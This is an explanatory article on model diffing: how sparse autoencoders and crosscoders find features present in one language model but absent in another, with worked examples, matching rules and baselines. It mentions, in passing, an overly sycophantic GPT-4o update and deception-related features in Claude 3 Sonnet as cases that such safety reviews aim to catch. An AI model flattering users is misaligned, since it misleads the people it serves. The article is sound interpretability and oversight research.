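# Finding features present in one language model but absent in another

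## What it means for one model to have a feature that another lacks

Model diffing means comparing the internal workings of two neural networks to find how they differ. The name comes from software development, where a "diff" lists the lines that changed between two versions of a program. For language models, the list consists of concepts, some that both models represent internally and some that only one does. The two models may be an original and its fine-tuned version (fine-tuning is further training, usually on a much smaller dataset), successive releases from one developer, or models of different designs from different companies.

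Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, trace the idea of model diffing to OpenAI's Clarity Team, which described the problem in 2018. Programmers review a change to a program without rereading all of it, and the hope was that safety reviewers could likewise concentrate on how a new model differs from the one already in use. Reviewers would not have to decide in advance what to test, as they do with a benchmark for flattery, which can find little else. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, give the example of an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that turned out to be overly sycophantic. Model diffing could hypothetically have flagged the change before the update reached the public. Fine-tuned models are a natural place to start, because several results suggest that fine-tuning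 makes a small set of changes and leaves most of the model as it was.

### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. The model's design fixes the length of this vector. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared one model whose activations have 4,096 numbers with another whose activations have 2,880, so they could not subtract one activation from the other.

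The individual numbers in a model's activations are a poor guide to what the model represents. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a single neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers therefore look for features, which are concepts or patterns that a model represents as directions in the space of its activations. If two features with directions W₁ and W₂ are present with strengths x₁ and x₂, the activation contains the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022, *Toy Models of Superposition*). Researchers can estimate a feature's strength by projecting the activation onto the feature's direction. Adding or subtracting the direction while the model runs, known as steering, shows how the feature affects the output.

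The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that models represent concepts as directions. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) judge it a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others. Where it fails, a method that searches only for directions will report a concept as missing when the model stores it in some other form.

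A space of 4,096 dimensions can hold at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model seems to need far more concepts than that. Elhage and colleagues trained a very small network to compress five features into two dimensions and then restore them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was active only rarely, the network stored more than two by letting their directions overlap. In superposition, a model stores more features than it has dimensions, using directions that are only roughly perpendicular. This causes interference, because one active feature looks like slight activity in others, but the interference stays low as long as few features are active at once. Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, though most methods for comparing models build on it.

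### The sparse autoencoder

If features overlap in this way, no simple change of coordinates will separate them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few of them. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used the following form, given here in slightly simplified notation. For an activation x, the rebuilt version is

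x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ, where fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ).

Each entry i of the dictionary is a latent. The vector eᵢ and the number cᵢ determine how strongly the latent responds to x, and ReLU turns negative responses into zero. The decoder vector dᵢ is the direction that the latent adds to the rebuilt activation, and b is a constant offset. Training adjusts all of these to minimise, on average over many tokens, the loss

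L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds an amount proportional to the strength of each active latent. The number λ sets the tradeoff between reconstruction error and the number and strength of active latents. The penalty includes the length ‖dᵢ‖ because otherwise training could make every fᵢ tiny and every decoder vector long, which would bring the penalty close to zero without changing the reconstruction.

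A latent is a dictionary entry learned because it helps reconstruct activations, and it may or may not correspond to a real feature of the model. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the latents were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them in that dictionary. In a comparison with another model, the remaining boroughs might have looked like concepts that Sonnet lacked.

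### Three meanings of "absent"

Suppose a comparison finds a feature for legal citations in model A and none in model B. This could mean that no direction in B becomes active on the same texts and has the same effect on the output. It could mean that no weighted sum of B's activation values separates texts that contain legal citations from texts that do not. Or it could mean that B cannot explain what a legal citation is, or never writes one. The three claims require different evidence, and any one of them can be true while another is false.

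B can lack a matching direction even when the information is easy to read from it. For example, B might have separate directions for the names of courts, years in brackets and the names of the parties. A weighted sum of the three would pick out legal citations quite well, even if B itself never combines them. Researchers call a trained weighted sum like this a linear probe. Barez and colleagues explain that a successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

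A failed linear probe doesn't prove that a model lacks the information, because the information may be present in a form that a weighted sum cannot express. For example, suppose two features are each either on or off. No weighted sum with a cut-off can correctly identify whether exactly one is on in all four cases, even though the two values determine the answer.

Strictly speaking, a language model's activations are almost never missing any information about the input. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in standard transformer language models, under mild assumptions, two different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token. They found no exceptions in billions of comparisons across six models, and they built an algorithm that recovers the exact text of a prompt from one layer's activations.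 A powerful enough decoder could therefore work out from the activations anything that can be worked out from the prompt. A claim that information is absent only makes sense relative to a limited decoder, which in this field is nearly always linear.

A model that lacks a feature may still know about the concept the feature represents. Using a crosscoder, a dictionary trained on two models at once, Jiralerspong and Bricken found a "Chinese Communist Party alignment" feature in Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and no counterpart in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They caution that this does not mean Llama is unaware of the idea. They claim that Qwen has a distinct direction for it, that this direction has no direct linear analogue in Llama's activations, and that it is associated with a concrete difference in behaviour. Llama may well be able to describe the Party's positions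 using other features.

A model can also have a feature and not act on it. Templeton and colleagues, who found features related to deception in Claude 3 Sonnet, warn that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different. Differences in behaviour can be found more directly by comparing models' answers. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes a procedure that collects two models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts. A third model then proposes statements of the form "model A does X more than model B", and a judge model checks them. The procedure needs only the models' answers, not their activations, so it cannot distinguish a model that has acquired a new concept from one that has begun to use an old concept differently.

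An exclusive feature is a feature of one model that has no matching direction in the other. The claim that a model has such a feature is the narrowest of the three, and the one that dictionaries of directions are suited to test.

### A small example

Matching directions are hard to find because two models may use different coordinates. For example, two models, A and B, might each have activations of only four numbers. Both represent French text, computer code and questions, but only A represents legal citations and only B represents recipes. A happens to use one coordinate for each of its concepts. B represents its concepts along four other perpendicular directions, which are the coordinate axes after a rotation.

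| Concept | Direction in model A | Direction in model B |
|---|---|---|
| French text | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
| Computer code | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) |
| Question | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) |
| Legal citation | (0, 0, 0, 1) | none |
| Recipe | none | (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5) |

If both models read a question in French, and each represents "French text" with strength 2 and "question" with strength 1, the activation in A is (2, 0, 1, 0). In B it is 2 × (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) + 1 × (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) = (1.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0.5). The two vectors differ in every coordinate, although the models represent the same features with the same strengths. Projecting B's activation onto B's own directions recovers those strengths, giving 2 for French, 1 for question and 0 for the other two.

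Comparing the directions themselves does not help either. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. It is 0.5 between "French text" in A and "French text" in B, but also 0.5 between "French text" in A and "recipe" in B. All sixteen pairs score either 0.5 or −0.5, and the sign is unrelated to the features' meanings.

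Real models have the same freedom. Suppose part of a network computes F(x) = W_out σ(W_in x), where W_in and W_out are weight matrices and σ is a nonlinear function. Let Q be a rotation, whose transpose Qᵀ undoes it. Replace x with Qx, W_in with W_in Qᵀ, and W_out with Q W_out. The nonlinear function then receives W_in QᵀQx = W_in x, as before, and the result is QF(x), the old result in rotated coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives this argument and notes that LayerNorm, a common normalisation step, must be rewritten first because it treats one direction specially. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) proves that a language model transformed in this way gives the same output as the original for every input.

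Two models trained separately are therefore unlikely to end up with the same coordinates. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes, from experiments on small models, that transformers of the same design trained from different random starting points compute the same function up to a rotation. Models of different designs probably differ by more than a rotation. In their synthetic version of the problem, Jiralerspong and Bricken gave model B a random linear transformation and a shift instead of a pure rotation. A fine-tuned model is an easier case because it starts from the original model's coordinates, but individual features can still move.

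Finding the rotation between the two models and undoing it does not solve the problem. In the example, a researcher who knows that French, code and questions correspond could look for the rotation that carries A's three vectors onto B's three. Only one rotation does so, and it sends A's "legal citation" exactly onto B's "recipe", because no other perpendicular direction is left. The two directions now match perfectly even though the concepts are unrelated, so the researcher has to compare the texts that activate them to tell them apart.

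### The two kinds of error

The example shows both kinds of mistake that are possible in a comparison. A false exclusive is a feature that both models have but that a method assigns to only one. Matching the original coordinates one by one would produce three false exclusives: French text, computer code and questions. A missed exclusive is a feature that only one model has but that the method classes as shared or fails to find. Aligning the two spaces and relying on the geometry would produce two missed exclusives, because legal citations and recipes would be mistaken for a single shared feature.

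A feature can falsely appear exclusive to one model because fine-tuning rotated its direction without changing its meaning. Barez and colleagues note that dictionary methods currently cannot distinguish such a feature from a new one, and they advise treating supposedly exclusive features as hypotheses. Errors can also arise when a dictionary lacks an entry for something its model represents. If B's dictionary lacks an entry for a shared feature that A's dictionary includes, the feature looks exclusive to A. If A's dictionary lacks an entry for a feature that only A has, the comparison misses the difference.

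Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that in a safety review, missing an exclusive feature is worse than wrongly reporting one, since further tests can weed out false alarms. That is reasonable as long as there are few enough false alarms to test. Missed features are also harder to count. In synthetic data, researchers can count both errors because they know which features are exclusive. Jiralerspong and Bricken's version has 2,048 concepts in 256 dimensions, with about 51 exclusive to each model. No such list exists for real models. A researcher can expose a false alarm by finding the feature in the other model, but a missed feature leaves nothing in the results to check and is discovered only if another method or training run happens to find it.

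## Training a dictionary for each model and matching the entries

The most direct way to look for exclusive features is to train a separate sparse autoencoder on each model and compare the two dictionaries. Each dictionary lists its latents in an arbitrary order, so a researcher has to match them by their activations. The researcher runs both models on the same text and records how strongly every latent activates on every token. For each latent in model A's dictionary, the researcher finds the most similar latent in model B's. If the similarity reaches a chosen cut-off, the pair counts as shared. Otherwise, A's latent is an exclusive latent, a candidate for a feature that B lacks.

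### Rules for matching

Researchers use two main measures of similarity. The first compares when the latents are active. If latent i of model A has activation aᵢ(t) on token t, and latent j of model B has activation bⱼ(t), their Pearson correlation is

r(i, j) = mean over t of [(aᵢ(t) − āᵢ)(bⱼ(t) − b̄ⱼ)] / (σᵢσⱼ),

where āᵢ and b̄ⱼ are the latents' average activations and σᵢ and σⱼ their standard deviations. The correlation is 1 if the two latents rise and fall together in exact proportion, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Latent i's score is its highest correlation with any latent of B, the maximum pairwise Pearson correlation. This measure never compares the two models' vectors, so the models can use different coordinates and have activations of different lengths. However, token t must be the same piece of text for both models, so they need a common tokenizer, the component that splits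 text into tokens.

The second measure is the cosine similarity of the decoder vectors, dᵢ · d′ⱼ / (‖dᵢ‖ ‖d′ⱼ‖). It requires no text, but both dictionaries must describe the same activation space. This is true of two dictionaries for one model, and roughly true of dictionaries for a model and its fine-tuned version. For two models trained separately, the result is meaningless unless the researcher first learns a linear map, known as a stitching map, between the two spaces.

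For any similarity measure S(i, j), latents can be paired in several ways. The table gives three pairing rules, with τ as the cut-off. The last column applies each rule, with τ = 0.7, to two tiny dictionaries. In this example, latent A1 has a similarity of 0.90 with B1 and 0.80 with B2, while A2 has 0.85 with B1 and 0.30 with B2.

| Rule | Latent i of A has a match if | Matches in the example |
|---|---|---|
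| One-way | its highest similarity, maxⱼ S(i, j), is at least τ | A1–B1 and A2–B1 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | i and j are each other's most similar latent, and S(i, j) ≥ τ | A1–B1 only |
| One-to-one assignment | S(i, π(i)) ≥ τ, where π is the pairing with the largest total Σᵢ S(i, π(i)) | A1–B2 and A2–B1 |

The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the best one-to-one pairing efficiently. In the example, it pairs A1 with its second-best match, which raises the total from 1.20 to 1.65. On real dictionaries, one-way and one-to-one matching give very similar results. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found almost the same share of matched latents with either rule. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the two sets of matched latents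 overlapped by about 98%.

### Early comparisons between models

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024), one of the first comparisons across architectures, matched latents between Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M. Pythia is a transformer, which looks back at earlier tokens, while Mamba is a state space model, which carries information forward in a running state. Both models use the same tokenizer and were trained on the same text. The researchers trained an SAE with 24,576 latents after each of Pythia's 12 layers and each of Mamba's 24. They then ran both models on one million tokens and, for each Pythia latent, found the most correlated latent in any Mamba layer. These highest correlations averaged 0.74, and more than 30% of Pythia's latents had a match above 0.95.

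Wang and colleagues ran controls to help interpret the average of 0.74 between Pythia and Mamba. A second set of SAEs trained on the same Pythia model gave an average of 0.81, and SAEs trained on a Pythia model that differed only in its random seed gave 0.76. Changing only the dictionary therefore puts the average 0.19 below a perfect match. Retraining the model lowers it by another 0.05, and switching from a transformer to Mamba lowers it by only another 0.02. Matching individual neurons instead of latents gave almost no correlation between Pythia and Mamba.

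The study set no cut-off for a good match, so it doesn't report what share of latents lack one. The closest figure is each latent's best correlation in Mamba minus its best correlation in the retrained Pythia, which was between −0.22 and 0.14 for 90% of latents. The change in architecture therefore lowered the best correlation by more than 0.22 for at most a tenth of Pythia's roughly 295,000 latents.

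Latents often had low correlations for reasons other than being exclusive to one model. Those that scored below about 0.2 were mostly uninterpretable, with no visible pattern in the text that activated them. Scores between 0.3 and 0.8 were typical of complex features, where two latents responded to the same theme but their relative strength varied from passage to passage. Pairs that scored close to 1 mostly responded to single tokens. A high cut-off would therefore mislabel many complex features as exclusive, and these probably matter most in a safety review.

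In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) applied the same correlation rule to pairs of related models, such as Google's Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They discarded latent pairs whose strongest activations fell on punctuation or spaces, pairs with no top token in common, and pairs in which several latents shared one partner. About 10 to 30% of pairs remained in the main experiments. The geometry of the remaining latents was often similar in the two models. For one pair of middle layers in the two Gemma models, a measure of how well two sets of vectors line up after a linear transformation was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for randomly paired latents.

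The other 70 to 90% cannot be counted as exclusive, because the filters removed bad pairings as well as latents that had no partner. The result also depended heavily on the quality of the dictionaries. When Lan and colleagues trained their own SAEs on 100 million tokens, instead of the roughly 8 billion behind some of the published ones, only about 2 to 4% of pairs typically remained, even between two dictionaries for the same model. The correlations in the main experiments came from at most about 30,000 tokens. A latent that is active on one token in 10,000 would respond about three times in that much text, too few for a reliable correlation.

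### Why a latent can lack a partner

An SAE's initial weights depend on a random seed. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order but different seeds. They matched encoder vectors and decoder vectors separately, and counted a latent as shared if both matchings chose the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Someone who thought the two Pythia SAEs came from different models would have wrongly concluded from this method that 58% of the latents were exclusive to one model.

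Many of the unmatched latents had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 in an automated test. The latent assigned to it in the other dictionary responded to characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English, and the similarity between the two was 0.10. A convincing description of an unmatched latent therefore isn't evidence that the other model lacks the feature.

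Agreement across seeds varies widely. At the same cut-off, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) found in *FaithfulSAE* that 54% of latents matched for GPT-2 Small but only 11% for Llama 3.1 8B. Very small dictionaries agree much better. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), dictionaries of 15 latents matched at an average rate of 93%. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement fell as they added latents and rose with longer training. A baseline measured on one model or dictionary size therefore cannot be used for another.

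Training more dictionaries still leaves many latents unmatched. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in each had no match in the other eight. If every latent had the same independent 58% chance of going unmatched in each comparison, only 0.58⁸, or about 1.3%, would be missing from all eight. Evidently, the same latents tend to go unmatched in each comparison.

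Gerasimov and colleagues measured this for individual latents by training 96 SAEs on GPT-2 with different seeds. For latent i they estimated the probability of reappearing as

p̂ᵢ = Xᵢ / N,

where N is the number of other dictionaries, here 95, and Xᵢ is the number of them that contain a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The average was about 0.75, but relatively few latents were near the average. Many reappeared in nearly every dictionary, and a smaller group in almost none. The unstable latents had an average feature density of 0.18%, against 0.44% for the stable ones, and they more often responded to fragments of words or to punctuation.

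Unstable latents rarely reappeared individually, but as a group they spanned much the same region of activation space in every dictionary, so they are not simply noise. Suppose one dictionary covers a three-dimensional region with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), while another uses (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) and (2/3, −1/3, 2/3). The directions within each set are perpendicular and span the whole region, but no direction in one set has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any direction in the other. At a cut-off of 0.7, all six latents would count as exclusive.

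A dictionary can also divide one feature among several latents, which is known as feature splitting. Model A's dictionary might have one latent for legal citations, active on 1% of tokens, while B's has two, one for criminal cases and one for civil cases, each active on half of those tokens. If every latent is either on or off, A's latent has a correlation of about 0.71 with each of B's. With m equal parts the correlation is roughly 1/√m, so a feature that both models represent falls below a cut-off of 0.7 if one dictionary splits it into three equal parts, which gives 0.58. Feature absorption is a related problem. A latent for words starting with L might stay inactive on "lion" because a more specific latent for "lion" is active instead, which lowers the first latent's correlation with a latent in the other dictionary that is active on all words starting with L.

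### How much depends on the cut-off

The number of exclusive latents depends heavily on how a match is defined. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) trained dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B on different amounts of data and compared each with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. The dictionaries used BatchTopK, which enforces sparsity by keeping only the strongest latent activations in a batch. The paper counted the latents that had the same partner in the encoder and decoder matchings, first with no minimum similarity and then with a minimum of 0.7.

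| Tokens used to train the smaller dictionary | Same partner, no minimum | Same partner, similarity of at least 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

With 5 million tokens, either a third or nearly all of the latents lack a match, depending on the cut-off, even though both dictionaries describe the same model. Lowering the cut-off is risky because it accepts pairs that mean different things. In one example from another type of SAE, a latent for medical topics was paired with one that responded to mathematical expressions and code, with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6. With a cut-off that low, a feature present in only one model could easily be matched to an unrelated latent and missed.

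### Subtracting the disagreement within one model

Two dictionaries for the same model already disagree, so the share of latents left unmatched between two models means little until the researcher subtracts this disagreement. Let u be the share of A's latents with no match in B's dictionary, and let s be the share with no match in a second dictionary for A, trained with a different seed. A difference between the models might explain the excess, u − s.

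For example, a researcher might compare Pythia-160M with a fine-tuned version of it and find that 62% of 32,768 latents (about 20,300) have no match. Paulo and Belrose's figures imply that 58%, or about 19,000, would have gone unmatched even if fine-tuning had changed nothing. The excess is 4 percentage points, or about 1,300 latents.

This is likely to be an underestimate, because some latents for exclusive features would also have failed to reappear in a second dictionary for A. Suppose a share e of A's latents represent exclusive features and never find a partner in B, while the rest go unmatched at the usual rate s. Then

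u = e + (1 − e)s, which gives e = (u − s) / (1 − s).

With the numbers above, e is 0.04 / 0.42, or about 9.5%, which is roughly 3,100 latents. By the same formula, a very strict cut-off is unhelpful. If only 2.2% of latents match within one model, as in the first row of the table, s is 97.8%, and the excess would be only about 0.2 percentage points even if a tenth of A's latents represented exclusive features.

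The subtraction only works if the two comparisons differ only in the model. Both need the same dictionary size, sparsity, training text, matching rule and cut-off, and each must compare dictionaries trained from different seeds. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) shows how easily this can go wrong. It compared language models with copies that had 20 to 60% of their weights set to zero, and matched latents as mutual nearest neighbours, with 0.7 as the main cut-off. After the mildest pruning of Gemma 3 1B with the Wanda method, 84% of the original model's latents had a match in the pruned model's dictionary, but only 2.7% of latents matched between two dictionaries for the unpruned model.

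Borobia and colleagues treat the low figure as a floor and conclude that the much higher match rates reflect real effects of pruning. But the excess here is 16% − 97%, or about −81 percentage points, and a pruned model should not resemble the original more closely than the original resembles itself. The likely reason is that the comparisons between models used seed 0 as the reference, so both dictionaries probably started from the same random weights, while the dictionaries in the baseline did not. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about Gemma Scope, Google's published collection of SAEs, all of which started from one seed. They suspect that the shared seed helped *Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) match latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2. The pruning results can still be compared with each other. At 60% pruning, 17% of latents matched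 after pruning with Wanda, but only 1% matched after removing the smallest weights.

Even a well-chosen baseline doesn't identify which 1,300 of the 20,300 unmatched latents are worth examining. Gerasimov and colleagues' reappearance probability suggests a way to choose them, if the researcher trains several dictionaries for each model. Suppose a latent reappears in 95% of A's dictionaries. If B had the same feature and its dictionaries captured it equally reliably, the chance that five independent dictionaries for B would all miss it is 0.05⁵, or about three in ten million. For a latent that reappears only 42% of the time, the chance is 0.58⁵, or 6.6%, so more than 2,000 of 32,768 such latents would wrongly appear exclusive to A.

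Stable latents that never appear in B's dictionaries are therefore much better candidates, although those dictionaries might all split the feature in the same way. This method also takes considerable compute, since training five dictionaries for each model means ten training runs for every layer compared. A single dictionary trained on all the models at once, such as the one *SharedSAE* (2026) describes for four model families, removes the matching step.

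## Training one dictionary for both models: the crosscoder

A crosscoder is a single sparse dictionary for the activations of two models, in which each latent has one activation shared by both. Lindsey and colleagues introduced the method in October 2024, first to follow features through the layers of one model and then to compare two models.

### From paired activations to two reconstructions

The researcher runs models A and B on the same text and records both activations for each token, xᴬ and xᴮ, usually at a middle layer. The crosscoder computes each latent's activation from the pair:

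fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢᴬ · xᴬ + eᵢᴮ · xᴮ + cᵢ).

It then rebuilds each model's activation from the same latent activations, using a different set of decoder vectors for each model:

x̂ᴬ = bᴬ + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢᴬ and x̂ᴮ = bᴮ + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢᴮ.

Training minimises the following loss, averaged over many tokens:

L = ‖xᴬ − x̂ᴬ‖² + ‖xᴮ − x̂ᴮ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖).

A latent's two decoder vectors can point in different directions, so the models don't need to share coordinates. A crosscoder treats a feature as the same in both models if it is active on the same tokens, even if its direction differs between them.

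In the earlier example of two four-number models, a question in French produced the activations (2, 0, 1, 0) in A and (1.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0.5) in B. A shared latent for French text could have the encoder vectors (0.5, 0, 0, 0) for A and (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) for B. Each model then contributes 1 to the latent's activation, for a total of 2. If the latent's decoder vectors are (1, 0, 0, 0) for A and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) for B, it adds (2, 0, 0, 0) to A's reconstruction and (1, 1, 1, 1) to B's.

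A latent for legal citations, which only A represents, would have the decoder vector (0, 0, 0, 1) for A and a vector of zeros for B. On a citation of strength 3, it adds (0, 0, 0, 3) to A's reconstruction and nothing to B's. A latent for recipes, which only B represents, would add (1, −1, −1, 1) to B's reconstruction on a recipe of strength 2 and nothing to A's. Aligning the two spaces by a rotation had merged legal citations with recipes, but a crosscoder can give them separate latents because the two features are active on different texts.

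### Why the penalty adds the two lengths separately

The sparsity penalty multiplies each latent's activation by ‖dᴬ‖ + ‖dᴮ‖, the sum of its two decoder vectors' lengths. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025) report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that this sum leads to exclusive latents, while the length of the two vectors joined into one, √(‖dᴬ‖² + ‖dᴮ‖²), does not.

The reason is that the two penalties treat short decoder vectors differently. Suppose a latent's vector has length 1 in A and 0.1 in B. For each unit of activation, B's vector adds 0.1 to the penalty with the sum, but only √1.01 − 1, or about 0.005, with the joint length. As B's vector gets shorter, the amount it adds falls in proportion to its length with the sum, and to the square of its length with the joint version. The joint penalty therefore puts almost no pressure on short vectors, and a slight correlation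 between the latent and B's activations is enough to keep one from shrinking to zero. The sum puts the same pressure on a vector of any length, so B's vector shrinks to zero unless it improves B's reconstruction enough to outweigh the penalty it adds.

The joint length also favours merging exclusive latents into shared ones. A latent of length 1 in both models adds 1.41 to the penalty per unit of activation, while two exclusive latents of length 1, one for each model, add 2 in total. With the sum, both arrangements add 2. This removes the bias towards shared latents, but some shared features can then look exclusive, because the penalty does not favour one shared latent over two exclusive ones. Lindsey and colleagues suggest using the joint length when exclusive latents are not the goal, because it achieves a better balance between reconstruction error and the number of active latents.

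### The relative decoder norm

After training, researchers classify each latent by comparing the lengths of its two decoder vectors. This measure, the relative decoder norm, has two definitions:

R = ‖dᴮ‖ / (‖dᴬ‖ + ‖dᴮ‖)

Δ = ½ [1 + (‖dᴮ‖ − ‖dᴬ‖) / max(‖dᴬ‖, ‖dᴮ‖)].

Both definitions range from 0, for a latent that contributes only to A, to 1, for a latent that contributes only to B, and equal 0.5 when the lengths are the same. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) uses the first definition and *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) uses the second, but both papers credit the measure to Lindsey and colleagues.

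The cut-offs also vary. Minder and colleagues call a latent exclusive if it scores between 0 and 0.1 or between 0.9 and 1, and shared if it scores between 0.4 and 0.6. Latents with other scores belong to neither class. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues count only scores below 0.05 or above 0.95 as exclusive. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) finds the boundaries between groups by fitting a mixture of bell curves to the scores instead of using fixed cut-offs.

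In a trained crosscoder the lengths are rarely exactly equal or exactly zero. The table gives four invented latents with more realistic lengths.

| Latent | Length in A | Length in B | R | Δ | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French text | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.45 | Shared |
| Legal citation | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | Exclusive to A |
| Recipe | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | Exclusive to B |
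| Computer code | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.93 | Depends on the definition |

With a cut-off of 0.9, the latent for computer code is exclusive to B under Δ but not under R. If a latent's vector for B is the longer one and the other model's vector is k times as long, the latent scores 1/(1 + k) on R and 1 − k/2 on Δ. A cut-off of 0.9 therefore allows the shorter vector to be up to 11% as long as the longer one under R, and up to 20% under Δ. Counts of exclusive latents from two papers are directly comparable only if the papers use the same definition and cut-offs. Some latents that count as exclusive also contribute a little to the other model's reconstruction.

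### The first comparison: Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents formed three clear clusters by relative decoder norm: those exclusive to the base model, those exclusive to the fine-tuned model, and those shared by both. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 exclusive latents, so about 99% of the latents were exclusive to neither.

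Some of the latents exclusive to the base model responded to human-assistant conversations of a kind that Claude's training discourages. One was active on dialogues with a smartphone assistant. Fine-tuning could plausibly remove such a feature, since a base model has to imitate every kind of assistant in its training text, while Claude has to behave as only one. Lindsey and colleagues chose these examples by hand, though, and could not readily identify a meaning for most of the exclusive latents. They had more success when they started from particular tokens of interest and looked at which latents were active there.

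In later comparisons of smaller Claude models, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that the interpretable latents exclusive to one model were similar to those exclusive to the other. In a base model and its assistant version, for example, both sets responded to text about chatbot behaviour. If the crosscoder had cleanly separated what fine-tuning removed from what it added, the two sets should have differed more. The exclusive latents were also active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to texts that seemed unrelated to each other.

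The method extends to more than two models. Lindsey and colleagues trained another crosscoder on ten layers from each of three models of increasing size, which gave every latent 30 decoder vectors. They grouped layers that tended to share latents. The early layers of all three models formed one group and the late layers another, but the middle layers of the smallest model were separate from those of the two larger ones. This suggests that the larger models represent things in their middle layers that the smallest does not, although the researchers had not yet examined which features were responsible.

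### The open replication on Gemma-2 2B

Anthropic's models are not public, so other researchers could not check the result directly. Within days, *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison on Google's Gemma-2 2B and its chat version. Its crosscoder, published along with the code, had 16,384 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens, half from the Pile (a large collection of web pages, books and other text) and half from real conversations with chatbots.

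On average, 81 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained about 77% of the variance in both models' activations. When Kissane and colleagues replaced the real activations with the reconstructions in the running models, they preserved about 95% of the predictive performance that the models lose when the activations are set to zero. That percentage overstates the quality of the reconstructions, because setting a middle layer to zero damages a model severely. The unexplained 23% of the variance could also contain differences between the models that no latent represents.

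The three clusters appeared again, but the chat model had far more exclusive latents than the base model, about 225 compared with about 60. Minder and colleagues later recounted the latents in the same crosscoder with their own cut-offs and found 265 exclusive to the chat model, 98 exclusive to the base model, 14,652 shared and 1,369 in the gaps between clusters. The change of cut-offs reduced the ratio of chat-exclusive to base-exclusive latents from nearly four to one to less than three to one.

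Kissane and colleagues did not know whether the asymmetry was specific to Gemma or came from their training setup. In Anthropic's models, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues consistently found nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents for the two models being compared. When they generated synthetic activations with different numbers of exclusive features in each model, the crosscoder's counts followed the true proportions. Crosscoders evidently don't produce equal counts automatically, so the equality must come from Anthropic's models or from how the team trained the crosscoders. Removing chat transcripts from the training text reduced the number of exclusive latents by about 20% but left the two models' counts nearly equal.

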